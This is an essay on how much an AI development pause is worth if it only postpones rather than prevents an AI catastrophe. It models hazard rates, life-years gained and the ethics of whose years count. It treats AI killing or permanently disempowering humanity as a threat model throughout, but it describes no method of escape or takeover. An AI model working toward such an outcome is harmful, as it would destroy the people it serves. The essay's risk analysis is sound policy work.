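# The value of postponing an AI catastrophe that is not prevented

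## The difference between postponing a catastrophe and preventing it

Many AI researchers take seriously the possibility that AI systems far more capable than people will kill everyone or permanently take control of the world. Much of the writing on this danger is about how to prevent it. A narrower question is how much a delay is worth if it only moves the catastrophe to a later date. The answer depends partly on how the danger builds up over time, and partly on ethics, because people disagree about whose lives count and how much the distant future matters.

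Suppose AI would kill everyone in ten years, and a five-year pause in its development means that it kills everyone in fifteen. The people alive in the tenth year get up to five more years of life, and some parents have children they would not otherwise have had. These gains can matter even though everyone still dies. Few people think a doctor wastes effort by saving a patient's life, although every patient dies eventually.

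In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a paper on regulating the pace of AI, the economist Li Gan (2026) comes close to the first reaction: "Extra time is valuable only if safety research turns it into protection." Gan's model includes the services that AI customers receive and the probability of catastrophe, but it leaves out the value of the years of life that a postponement adds.

On 24 November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported alarm among staff at both companies about their employers' unreleased models. Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI and delayed training the company's next model by at least six weeks, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked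 the laboratories to agree on limits to how smart AI may get, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

### Hazard rates and safe states

Postponement moves a catastrophe to a later date without making it less likely to happen eventually. Prevention lowers the probability that it ever happens. People easily confuse the two because both make a catastrophe less likely before a particular date, and forecasts and policy targets usually specify a date.

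The hazard rate is the probability per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Cumulative risk is the probability that it has happened by a given date. Suppose the hazard rate is a constant 2% a year. The chance of getting through *n* years is then 0.98ⁿ, so cumulative risk is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 18% after 10 years, 87% after 100 and 98% after 200. Halving the rate to 1% a year raises the average wait for the catastrophe from 50 years to 100, but cumulative risk still climbs towards 100%. So even a policy that permanently halved the hazard rate would, strictly speaking, only postpone the catastrophe.

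A pause that brings the rate down to zero for five years and then ends shifts the whole curve five years to the right. Ten years from the start, cumulative risk is about 10% instead of 18%, so a government could truthfully say it had cut the decade's risk by nearly half. After a century, the risk is 85% with the pause and 87% without it. After two centuries, the difference is about a fifth of a percentage point.

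The same arithmetic applies to rules that cap the hazard rate. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of a rule that each company must incur less than 1% existential risk (the risk of extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) per month. A company at that limit would accumulate a risk of about 11% over one year and 70% over ten. A cap of this size therefore makes sense only as a temporary measure until something safer is in place.

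Such a bridge ends in a safe state, a lasting condition in which the hazard rate is close to zero. The philosopher Toby Ord calls much the same thing "existential security". *What is existential security*, an essay built around passages from Ord's book *The Precipice*, gives his figures. If humanity got existential risk down to 1% per century and kept it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average, which is about 5% of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead fell by a tenth every century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be a little over 90%. The essay adds its own example, in which the risk stops falling and stays at one in 100 trillion per year. Over a trillion years, that adds up to only about 1%.

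The essay's general condition, that risk should trend downwards indefinitely or settle at an extremely low level, is slightly too weak. Suppose the risk were 1% in the first century, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. The risk would fall for ever, but the cumulative risk would still approach 100%, because the sum of those fractions grows without limit. Survival is likely only if the risk falls fast enough that its total across all time stays small.

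These calculations treat danger as building up over time, but only part of the danger from AI does. Gan uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard comes from existing models and builds up for as long as people run them. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it builds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. A pause on new models stops step hazard from building up while the pause lasts, but state hazard keeps building up. Slowing down leaves the step hazard unchanged and adds months of state hazard. A pause can reduce the hazard rate to zero only if all the danger comes from models that nobody has built yet.

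### An asteroid and an operation

An attempt to deflect an asteroid may postpone an impact without preventing it. A spacecraft can change an asteroid's course by ramming it, but a badly aimed hit may send the asteroid through a gravitational keyhole, a region of space where a planet's gravity bends the orbit back towards a later collision. Makadia, Chesley and colleagues (2025), in *Keyhole-Based Site Selection for Kinetic Impact Deflection of Near-Earth Asteroids*, warn that a second mission could then be needed, possibly at much shorter notice. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Asteroid deflecting missions need to hit asteroids in a specific spot*, the new orbit might only delay the impact by a few years. Repeat encounters are common among the most closely watched asteroids. In April 2025, 36 asteroids scored −4 or higher on the Palermo scale, which ranks impact hazards, and 29 of them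 had orbits uncertain enough to allow more than one impact.

Postponing the asteroid's impact by a few years still has value, even though it changes only when the catastrophe happens. Until the asteroid returns, people live much as they did before, and the delay costs them nothing beyond the price of the mission.

A commenter named J Bostock looked at an AI pause in much this way in a 2025 exchange on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025). Even if a pause did almost nothing except delay the risk by five years, Bostock asked, wouldn't that still be worth having? If people would otherwise die of AI in ten years, five more years make their future half as long again. Bostock conceded that this is a far cry from all the good years that humanity might enjoy if it survived, and was willing to take it regardless. (The "half as long again" belongs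 to the ten-year forecast. With the catastrophe forty years off, the same pause would add an eighth.)

Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, accepted the point for asteroids but denied that it applies to AI. An asteroid has no upside, whereas advanced AI might greatly speed up medical research. If AI arrives later, so do the treatments, and some people alive now would die of age-related disease in the meantime. A pure delay of advanced AI, meaning one that leaves the risk at launch unchanged, postpones the benefits along with the danger.

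Surgery is a closer comparison for this case than an asteroid. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) models how long to wait before launching superintelligence, and likens humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient may die during surgery. Without it, the risk of dying on any one day is small but adds up, and the patient remains ill while waiting.

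The right comparison depends a good deal on how likely the launch is to go wrong. Bostock's example stipulates that AI kills everyone. If that is certain, a pause forfeits no cures, because nobody would survive to use them, and the asteroid comparison holds. Barnett's answer works only if there is a reasonable chance that things go well. In the same exchange, Ryan Greenblatt thought that if building powerful AI would kill 70% of people in expectation, and waiting did nothing to lower that figure, a common-sense view concerned with people alive today would favour indefinite delay. Greenblatt guessed that such a view would start to favour indefinite delay somewhere between 5% and 20% expected deaths, but was "pretty unsure". Barnett put the chance that AI directly causes human extinction within thirty years at roughly 4%, just below that range.

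Policies that directly delay dangerous AI, such as a pause, a moratorium or a limit on computing power, are time-buying strategies. They might well change the risk at launch too. Greenblatt expected that a well-timed two-year pause would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a large fraction, perhaps a half. Barnett doubted that a one-year pause would make a meaningful difference, arguing that safety research depends on feedback from developing the technology and using it in the real world. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Without that measurement, it helps to know what a delay would be worth if the research provided no protection, since any protection would add to that value.

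### Whose years count, and when

In her essay, Katja Grace treats the dispute over the pace of AI as largely factual, since everyone benefits from a great future and nobody benefits from being dead. Barnett replied that the disagreement is often about values too. In judging a delay, the most important value questions are whose interests count and whether later benefits count for less.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose. If a pause moves the catastrophe from year ten to year fifteen, the added years count for everyone alive today. A child born in year twelve would exist only because of the pause, so that child's life adds nothing to the case for pausing. Bostrom uses a narrower version that considers only the interests of existing people, and contrasts it with an impersonal perspective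 that includes every generation that may or may not come into existence. Barnett also leans largely toward a person-affecting view and describes unborn people as "merely potential".

On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. The child born in year twelve counts as much as the parents do, and so does someone born a million years later. This view leaves open whose welfare counts. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a longer essay by Barnett, describes the aim as maximising total utility without favouring any species or physical substrate. Barnett argues that AIs that replaced humanity might build a flourishing civilisation, whereas a large enough asteroid would leave nobody to build one. This contrast with asteroids concerns how much value a catastrophe destroys, and is separate from the contrast about medical progress, which concerns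 what people lose by waiting.

A near-term view gives less weight to benefits the later they come. Bostrom's models include a version of this view called pure time preference, which means caring less about something simply because it is further in the future. Bostrom separately counts the chance of dying before a benefit arrives, which is a different reason to prefer having it early. At a discount rate of 3% a year, which Bostrom treats as a medium value, a good year of life 30 years from now counts for about two-fifths of a good year today, and one a century from now counts for about a twentieth. Because this view concerns when benefits arrive, not who receives them, a person can combine it with either a person-affecting view or the total view.

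## How many years a delay adds

On any of these views, the calculation starts from how many years the delay adds to civilisation's expected lifespan. A five-year pause in AI development adds fewer than five years if some of the danger persists during the pause, and it shortens the expected lifespan if waiting is more dangerous than going ahead.

### A pause under a constant hazard rate

If the hazard rate is a constant h per year, the chance that civilisation survives for t years is e^(−ht). Integrating this over all future time gives an expected remaining time of 1/h, which is 50 years if h is 2%. There is an even chance that the catastrophe comes within about 35 years, but a few very long futures raise the average.

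Now suppose that a pause lowers the rate to m for T years, after which it goes back to h. Civilisation can expect to live through (1 − e^(−mT))/m years of the pause, a little less than T, because the catastrophe might happen before the pause is over. The chance of reaching the end of the pause is e^(−mT), and a civilisation that gets there has 1/h expected years ahead of it, just as it had at the start. Adding the two parts and subtracting the original 1/h gives:

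gain in expected years = ((1 − e^(−mT))/m) × (1 − m/h)

A ten-year pause that lowers the annual rate from 2% to 0.5% gives a first factor of 9.75 years and a second of 0.75, for a gain of 7.3 years. The expected future grows from 50 years to about 57.3, although catastrophe remains certain in the end. The second factor is below 1 because a catastrophe during the pause would also destroy the 50 years expected after it. Each year of the pause carries a 0.5% chance of losing those 50 years, an expected loss of a quarter of a year, so it adds three-quarters of a year net.

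If the pause removes the danger entirely while it lasts, it adds exactly T years to the expected future, whatever h is. If the pause raises the hazard, for instance by moving the work to less careful developers, it shortens the expected future. Ten years at a hazard of 3% a year instead of 2% would shorten it by about 4.3 years, from 50 to 45.7.

These figures assume that the rate returns to 2% after the pause. If it rose to 2.4% instead, the expected future would be 49.4 years, slightly less than with no pause at all. If it rose only to 1.5%, because researchers had used the time well, the expected future would be 73 years. The later rate applies indefinitely, so a small change in it can affect the expected future more than the pause itself does.

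The formula does not need a constant hazard rate, which the philosopher David Thorstad also assumes in his Simple Model of humanity's future. Let E be the number of years that civilisation can expect without the pause, however the hazard rate changes, and suppose the pause delays that whole future by T years. Then E replaces 1/h, and the second factor becomes 1 − mE. The pause adds expected years only if the hazard rate during it is below 1/E. This limit falls as E grows, from 2% a year for a civilisation that can expect another 50 years to 0.01% a year for one that can expect 10,000.

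### A delay as a shift in humanity's trajectory

Counting expected years gives a year of hardship the same weight as a year of plenty. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord accounts for the difference with a curve whose height at each moment is the value of humanity at that moment. The area under the curve from today until humanity's end at time τ is the total value of the future. The curve's height is v0 today and vτ at the end.

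The height measures different things under different theories of value. For a classical utilitarian, it is all the happiness at a given time minus all the suffering. Ord's method suits theories on which value adds up over time, including the total view and some person-affecting views, but not theories that judge a future by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. If the height is always 1, the area is the number of years.

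Ord is mainly interested in advancing progress, and he treats a delay as the reverse. Delaying everything by a short time δt shifts the future part of the curve to the right and leaves a gap at the start. For Ord, the natural way to fill the gap is with a flat line at today's level, v0, which adds an area of v0·δt. The effect at the far end of the curve depends on what ends humanity.

Suppose the end comes at a fixed stage of technological development, which economists would call an endogenous end time. If progress slips by two years, so does the end, and the new future is two extra years followed by the whole of the old future. The delay therefore adds v0·δt, the value of those extra years. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord compares advancing progress in this situation to skipping a good early track on an album that gets steadily better. By the same analogy, a delay is like playing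 the early track twice.

Suppose instead that the end time is exogenous, meaning that humanity ends on a fixed calendar date, as it would if it lasted until the sun burned out. The delay still adds a slice at the start, but it pushes the last δt of the old curve past the end, so humanity loses a slice with an area of about vτ·δt. The net loss from the delay is about (vτ − v0)·δt, which is large if life at the end would have been much better than life today. This approximation is accurate to within 5% for a delay of up to a year, as long as the value of humanity changes by less than 5% a year.

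With v0 at 1 and vτ at 10, a two-year delay is worth +2 if it also postpones the end and −18 if the end is exogenous. Nobody knows which case applies, so let p be the chance that the end is exogenous. The expected value of the delay is (v0 − p·vτ)·δt. Ord makes the equivalent point about progress, that if the final years are ten times as good as present ones, a 10% chance of an exogenous end is enough to make advancing progress worthwhile in expectation.

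An AI that kills everyone soon after somebody builds it is a clear example of an endogenous end. If p is the chance that people survive the launch and last until some outside event kills them, a delay of δt adds (1 − p)·δt expected years, with every height set to 1. A five-year delay to a launch with a 70% chance of killing everyone therefore adds 3.5 expected years, because it adds five years in the futures where AI would have killed everyone and none in the rest.

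Neither of Ord's results depends directly on how long humanity lasts. A one-year shift is worth the same whether the future lasts a million years or a billion, unless the longer future also reaches a higher level of value. The benefit of reducing extinction risk, however, grows with the value of the whole future. For a species with a million-year future, Ord estimates that advancing progress by a year matters about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near term.

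Ord's model fits an AI pause imperfectly because it shifts every kind of progress at once, whereas a pause would leave much of medicine, engineering and politics moving. The added years might therefore be better than a flat line suggests, and later years might be better or worse, depending on which kinds of progress got ahead. If humanity's present value is negative, as someone who counts the suffering of farmed animals might think, adding more years like the present makes the total worse.

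Ord also warns that his conclusions may change once risk is spread over time, since both results compare one definite future with another. Advancing progress by a year might skip the coming year's danger along with its benefits, in which case a delay would make people live through that danger for longer. He distinguishes three possibilities. The survival curve, which gives humanity's chance of still existing at each date, might shift with progress, or it might stay where it is. The third possibility is that the hazard curve shifts, so that each level of technology carries its own annual danger for as long as people remain at that level.

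If a short delay of δt shifts the hazard curve later, it adds v0·δt in value but also exposes the rest of the future to today's hazard for an extra δt. If that hazard is h0 per year and the expected value of the future is V, the net change is about (v0 − h0·V)·δt. When value is counted in years, the term in parentheses is the 1 − mE from the pause formula. The net gain is the full v0·δt only if the delay itself carries no risk.

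### State risk and transition risk

Ord's first possibility corresponds to what Bostrom calls transition risk, and the third to what he calls state risk. These are the step hazard and state hazard in Gan's model. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the creation of the first superintelligence as an example of transition risk and asteroid strikes as an example of state risk. Waiting gives other state risks longer to accumulate, and people may meet other dangerous technologies in the meantime, but it does not by itself make the transition more dangerous.

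The natural part of that background risk is small. Based on the fossil record, Ord puts natural extinction risk below 1 in 1,000 per century, so ten years of waiting would add less than a 1 in 10,000 risk. The human-made part, from engineered pandemics or nuclear war, is larger and much harder to estimate.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) presents an economic model that covers both kinds of risk and the cases in between. Apart from the effect of safety policy, the hazard rate in the model is proportional to A^α × Ȧ^ζ, where A is the level of technology and Ȧ is the speed at which it advances. The exponent α determines how the hazard rate changes as technology becomes more advanced, and ζ (zeta) determines how it changes with the speed of advance.

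Going slower has two effects. It lowers the hazard per year if ζ is above zero, and it lengthens the time that people spend at each level of technology. The risk over a given stretch of progress is therefore proportional to Ȧ^(ζ − 1). Running the same stretch at half speed gives these results:

| ζ | Hazard per year | Time spent on the stretch | Total hazard over the stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | unchanged | doubled | doubled |
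| 0.5 | 29% lower | doubled | 41% higher |
| 1 | halved | doubled | unchanged |
| 2 | 75% lower | doubled | halved |

When ζ = 1, each new discovery carries a fixed risk regardless of how quickly it follows the last, so slowing down does not change the total risk. When ζ is above 1, speed itself adds risk, so making the same discoveries more slowly lowers the total.

If progress stops altogether rather than slowing down, the hazard in this formula falls to zero for any ζ above zero. This describes a pause on AI poorly, because the state hazard from existing models would continue. In a revised *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) themselves stress that stagnation is not perfectly safe if any risky technology already exists. They find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero.

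If all risk is state risk, stopping for good makes a catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might well have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If the shock recurred often enough, one of those standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

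But a catastrophe that is certain to happen eventually may still be a long way off. A world whose hazard rate stayed at 0.1% a year would last 1,000 years on average. If technological progress instead quickly raised the rate to 1%, and it stayed there, the world would last only a little over 100. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that faster progress can shorten civilisation's life expectancy in this way when catastrophe is unavoidable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) observed in a conference presentation of *Existential Risk and Growth* that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down, although caution about technology is usually associated with concern for the distant future.

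Their argument for faster progress depends on society eventually reaching a safe state. They think this is plausible because richer societies can give up more consumption for safety, so the hazard may rise for a time and then fall. In their illustrative simulation, today's hazard rate is 0.1% a year and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. Jumping ahead by ten years of progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, and a ten-year pause in progress at today's hazard rate would lower it by about as much.

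The result assumes that governments choose safety policy well and that all technologies speed up or slow down together. Neither assumption fits a pause on AI alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which safety measures improve over time, regardless of what happens to dangerous technology. In that example, there is some chance of lasting survival if technology grows slowly, but none if it grows fast enough. A pause on AI resembles this example if safety research can continue without stronger models, but less so if Barnett is right that the research depends on feedback from developing and using the technology.

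### Questions for a real proposal

Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, is specific enough to use as an example. As Gan (2026) describes it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart it in 2040. How many of those five years would civilisation gain?

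How many years a delay adds depends first on where the danger comes from. If it comes entirely from training stronger models, the five-year pause adds close to five years in any future where restarting training leads to catastrophe. If it comes from models already in use, the pause may add very little, and those models would be very capable by 2035.

Gan's illustrative scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* follows 18 months of full-speed development, from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that surpasses top experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Gan puts the state hazard at about 0.24% a month at the start. By the end, it is high enough for a 45% chance of catastrophe within a single month. Plan A would reach that level of capability years later and after much more safety research, so the 45% figure would not apply. But the higher the level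 at which a pause begins, the more dangerous the models that remain in use are likely to be.

The effect of a pause also depends on whether it stops whatever drives the hazard. A ban on training leaves the state hazard in place, although safety research during the ban might reduce it. If that research achieves nothing, a one-year pause at the start of the run in Gan's model only adds exposure, which raises the overall chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 75.7%. But the pause also postpones the most dangerous months by a year, so the catastrophe, if it happens, usually comes later. The overall probability does not measure that benefit.

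What happens when the pause ends may matter most. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months whether or not anyone is training new models, and research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. If developers returned to research at full scale after a one-year pause, the 18-month run would finish only about five months later than it would have without the pause. After a five-year pause, research would be 32 times as fast as before, and the run would take about one month, so the pause would postpone its end by a little over three and a half years. If ζ is above 1, meaning that hurrying is dangerous in itself, that month might also be far riskier than the original 18.

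Rules for the restart could prevent this. Gan calculates that, after a year's pause, a developer could follow its original schedule using an eighth of its computing power for research instead of half. An agreement would have to cap research at that share, and at a smaller one after a longer pause.

Limiting computing power without a pause also adds less time than the size of the limit suggests. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that halving the share of computing power devoted to research slows progress to about 71% of its previous pace. On the same scenario's figures, halving that share throughout would lengthen the 18-month run to about 22 months.

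The pause might also end before its official date. As computing power grows, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other country less time to respond. In Gan's worked example, which uses assumed payoffs for the two countries, a voluntary agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Plan A calls for a pause of 60 months. In the pause formula, T is how long the pause actually lasts.

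## What the added years are worth to people alive today

A delay that adds ten years to civilisation adds fewer than ten to the average life, because some people will die of other causes before then. The smaller number is the starting point for person-affecting views. AI might discover treatments that lengthen these lives, but it helps to value the timing of the catastrophe separately first.

### Counting life-years

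Suppose that everyone would otherwise die today, and that without the catastrophe the average person would have 40 years left. The simplest model of those 40 years is a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, so that the chance of still being alive after t years is e^(−t/40). Adding up that chance over a postponement of T years gives:

life-years gained per person = 40 × (1 − e^(−T/40))

| Postponement | Life-years gained per person | Total for 8.3 billion people |
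|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.99 | 8 billion |
| 5 years | 4.70 | 39 billion |
| 10 years | 8.85 | 73 billion |
| 40 years | 25.3 | 210 billion |
| 100 years | 36.7 | 305 billion |
| For ever | 40 | 332 billion |

Postponing the catastrophe by one year adds slightly less than a year to the average person's life, because about 2.5% of people die of other causes during that year, on average halfway through it. With a ten-year postponement, 22% of people die of other causes before the ten years are up, and the average gain is more than a year short of ten years.

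The model exaggerates this shortfall. At an annual death rate of 1/40, about 205 million people would die in the first year, but roughly 60 million people actually die each year. Real death rates are low for most of life and climb steeply in old age. A more realistic figure for the ten-year postponement is about 9.5 life-years per person.

The gain from postponement levels off as the delay gets longer, because nobody can gain more than the years they would have lived without the catastrophe. A ten-year postponement gives people alive today 22% of what prevention would give them, and a 100-year postponement gives them 92%. If only people alive today count, a long enough postponement is almost as good as prevention.

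The table assumes that the catastrophe would otherwise happen now. If it is ten years away, some people alive today will die before it arrives and gain nothing from a postponement. Moving it from year ten to year fifteen is therefore worth 3.7 life-years per person alive today, compared with 4.7 for moving it from now to year five.

The date of the catastrophe may also be uncertain. Suppose the hazard rate is a constant h per year, and a pause removes the danger for T years. Each person's gain is then the figure in the table multiplied by h/(h + 1/40), which is the chance that the catastrophe would have killed that person before anything else did. If h is 2%, this chance is 44%, and a ten-year pause adds ten years to civilisation's expected future but only 3.9 years to the life expectancy of someone alive today.

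These averages include people for whom more time is no benefit. The philosopher Roger Crisp accepts that longer lives are better for most people, but points out that extinction might be good for someone dying in agony that no drug can control.

### Lewis's estimate

Gregory Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, made a similar count to test the idea that reducing extinction risk matters only on the total view. Lewis assumed a world population of 7.6 billion, a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5 years. If everyone died tomorrow, each person would lose 32.5 years on average, for a total of 247 billion life-years.

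Lewis then assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly at 0.01% a year, and a project costing $1 billion a year that would lower the century's risk from 1% to 0.99%. With these single values, each year's spending removes a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and saves 247,000 expected life-years, at about $4,000 each. Using ranges of values instead, Lewis estimated about 330,000 life-years saved for each year of spending, at a mean cost of $9,200 per life-year, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. (The mean cost is higher than $1 billion divided by 330,000 because the cases where the project achieves very little raise it a lot.) Lewis concluded that the project would be a good buy by the standards of health spending in rich countries, though worse than the best global health programmes.

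Lewis calls the count of life-years "very naive". Subtracting the mean age from life expectancy at birth understates how long people have left, because someone who has reached 38 has already survived childhood and youth. The assumed risk affects the result far more. Matthew Barnett's estimate of a 4% chance that AI causes extinction within thirty years is equivalent to about 0.13% a year, thirteen times Lewis's figure. If $1 billion still reduced the risk by one hundredth of its level, the cost would fall to about $700 per life-year.

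Lewis counts everyone's full remaining lifetime, 32.5 years on average, as saved if the project averts the catastrophe. If the project only postponed it by ten years, each person would gain about 8.6 years on average, according to the constant-death-rate model. The cost per life-year would then be nearly four times as high, at about $35,000.

Another objection to estimates that cover a whole century is that today's population will age and other people will gradually replace it. If only people alive now count, a catastrophe in fifty years harms far fewer of them and takes fewer years from each. Suppose the death rate is a constant 1/40 per year and the risk is spread evenly over a century. Treating every year's catastrophe as though it struck today's population then overstates the expected loss by a factor of about 2.7. The true factor is larger, because survivors in this model always have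 an average of 40 years left, whereas real survivors have fewer as they age.

Lewis avoids most of this problem by valuing only a single year's spending, but notes that the same project would be worth less in ten years if only people alive today count. If the risk is low now and rises later, as Lewis thinks plausible, much of it will fall on people who are not alive today. This matters less for AI if the danger is only about a decade away.

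### Children born before the end

Roughly 130 million children are born each year, so about 1.3 billion will be born before year ten. If the catastrophe is postponed from year ten to year fifteen, another 650 million will be born in between. Person-affecting views disagree about how to treat the children born before year ten.

| Who gains | Life-years gained | If only people who exist now count | If everyone who will exist regardless counts | On the total view |
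|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 30 billion | counted | counted | counted |
| Children born before year ten | about 6 billion | not counted | counted, if the same children are born either way | counted |
| Children born between years ten and fifteen | about 1.6 billion | not counted | not counted | counted |

For a delay this short, the dispute changes the total by about a quarter at most. With longer delays, the children become more important.

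The view that only people who exist now count, which philosophers call presentism, gives different answers at different times. Today, a presentist values postponing the catastrophe from year ten to year fifteen at 30 billion life-years. In year ten, a presentist will value the same five years at 39 billion or more, because the children born in the meantime will then count. A government that reviewed its pause every year on presentist grounds would therefore later regret giving those children no weight. A presentist would also see nothing wrong with planting a bomb on a thousand-year timer, an example Lewis uses to explain why some people count everyone who will exist whatever we choose.

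Counting everyone who will exist whatever governments do has its own problem, because few future people meet that condition. In Holden Karnofsky's dialogue *Debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good*, one side makes this point about climate policy. Any large difference between two futures affects which sperm fertilise which eggs, and so eventually changes who is born. A pause in AI development would presumably do the same, by changing where people work and whom they meet. Taken strictly, this view therefore gives nearly the same answer as presentism. It can include the 1.3 billion children only by counting how many are born in both futures, whether or not they are the same individuals.

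Many people find it natural not to count children who would exist only because of the delay. *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* describes the philosopher John Broome's example of a couple who decide not to have a child because their own lives will be better without one. Most people do not think the couple had any moral reason to have the child for the sake of the happiness it would have enjoyed. Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality. It applies when the child's wellbeing would fall within a certain range. Below that range, most people do see a reason against having the child.

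The result is an asymmetry in which creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is neutral. As Karnofsky's dialogue points out, this has the awkward consequence that extinction starts to look like a great good, because every new life might be miserable and the chance that it will be happy counts for nothing.

The asymmetry is much less of a problem for postponement than for prevention. Suppose that 1% of the 650 million children born between year ten and year fifteen had lives not worth living. By year fifteen, those children would have lived about 16 million miserable years in total, while people alive today would have gained 30 billion life-years. Each miserable year would have to be nearly 2,000 times as bad as an ordinary year is good to outweigh that gain. Prevention allows an unlimited number of births, so even a tiny share of miserable lives could eventually outweigh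 any benefit to people alive today. Someone who accepts the asymmetry could therefore welcome a five-year postponement and still have doubts about prevention.

A child born in year twelve would die at age three. The total view counts three happy years as a small benefit, while most person-affecting views count them as neither a benefit nor a harm.

Such a life might be called a harm because death at three is a terrible loss. People usually measure that loss by the years the child would otherwise have had, but neither option gives the child those years. Postponing the catastrophe from year ten to year fifteen lets the child live for three years instead of never being born. Some philosophers would also count the loss as smaller than it looks. On Jeff McMahan's account, how bad a death is depends partly on how strongly the person who dies is connected psychologically to their would-be later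 self, and in a very young child that connection is weak.

A three-year life could still count as a harm if the neutral range applied to the total wellbeing in a life, because three happy years might add up to less than the lower limit. If the range applies to how good life is while it lasts, a happy three-year-old is well inside it. The second reading seems better to me as a guide to postponement, since nothing in the child's experience gives a reason to regret the life. Lewis notes a more basic disagreement, since some people do not measure how bad a death is by the years it takes away. For someone who thinks death is not bad for the person who dies, most of the life-years in this count have no value, whoever gains them.

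### Living with a foreseen end

The count so far treats each added year as an ordinary one, but people might live worse if they knew the end was coming. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) argues that contractualists, who judge conduct by whether it can be justified to each person, should count only two reasons against extinction: the pain and death of existing people, and psychological trauma. Postponement delays the deaths, but it may prolong the trauma if people foresee the end.

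Samuel Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, thinks the harm would go beyond fear. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but know that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after their death. Much of what they do would seem less worth doing. A cancer researcher, for example, works towards a cure that may be decades away, and even a cure found tomorrow would help people only briefly. Political reform, engineering and much of science have the same problem, and art and scholarship might too, because they would soon have no audience.

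Scheffler uses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity becomes infertile but everyone lives out a natural life, to separate this from grief for loved ones who would die early. He finds it plausible that such a world would sink into apathy and despair. He calls the core of this prediction the "afterlife conjecture", where "afterlife" means the survival of other people after one's own death. The conjecture is that without an afterlife in this sense, people would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, perhaps including reading novels and eating good meals.

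Scheffler allows that relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and that friendship would probably keep much of its importance. He doubts that people would cope even if they had always known they were the last generation. He also rejects the idea that the young would mind only because nobody would look after them in old age. If that were the only reason, a supply of robot carers would let them face the end of humanity calmly, which he finds incredible.

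Foreseeing the end could lower the value of the added years. In a different context, Lewis points out that halving the value of everyone's years would mean treating the whole population as though it had a condition about as bad as major depression or blindness. If a foreseen end did that to everyone, a ten-year postponement would still be worth 4.4 good years per person instead of 8.85. The added years would be worthless only if people would rather not live them.

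A postponement could do more harm if it also made people aware of the danger. Suppose the catastrophe would come without warning in year ten, but a pause moved it to year fifteen and everyone learned from the pause that it was coming. That knowledge would make the first ten years worse as well as the added five. In the constant-death-rate model, people would still be better off with the pause unless the knowledge made life more than about 29% worse. This is a harsh test of a pause, because a government can announce one without announcing that everyone will die when it ends.

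Keeping people ignorant would solve only part of the problem. Scheffler distinguishes what people value from what is actually valuable, and imagines a drug that makes people falsely believe that humanity will continue. People who took it would cheerfully return to their work, but the cancer research would still help almost nobody. The years before an unexpected catastrophe are as pleasant as ordinary ones, but some of the work done in them achieves less than people thought.

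Scheffler's argument may also make a long postponement more valuable than a count of life-years would show. He observes that hardly anyone is troubled by the thought of humanity ending in the remote future. People seem to need humanity to last for a healthy and indefinitely long time after their own deaths, but not for ever. Postponing the end from year ten to year fifteen would still leave it close for everyone, but postponing it to year two hundred would give people alive today back most of their long-term projects, as well as nearly all of their remaining years.

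Some later generation would then have to live with the approaching end. Scheffler reports James Lenman's view that, since humans will die out someday, it doesn't matter from an impersonal perspective whether this happens sooner or later. But Lenman thinks people have good "generation-centred reasons" to prefer later.

In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Travis Timmerman accepts that people might react as Scheffler predicts, but asks whether they should. He imagines an artist carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. The sculpture will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph it, and the guests will not discuss it with anyone else. If the artist learns halfway through carving that humanity has become infertile, the same people will still enjoy the sculpture just as much, so it is hard to see why it should be worth less.

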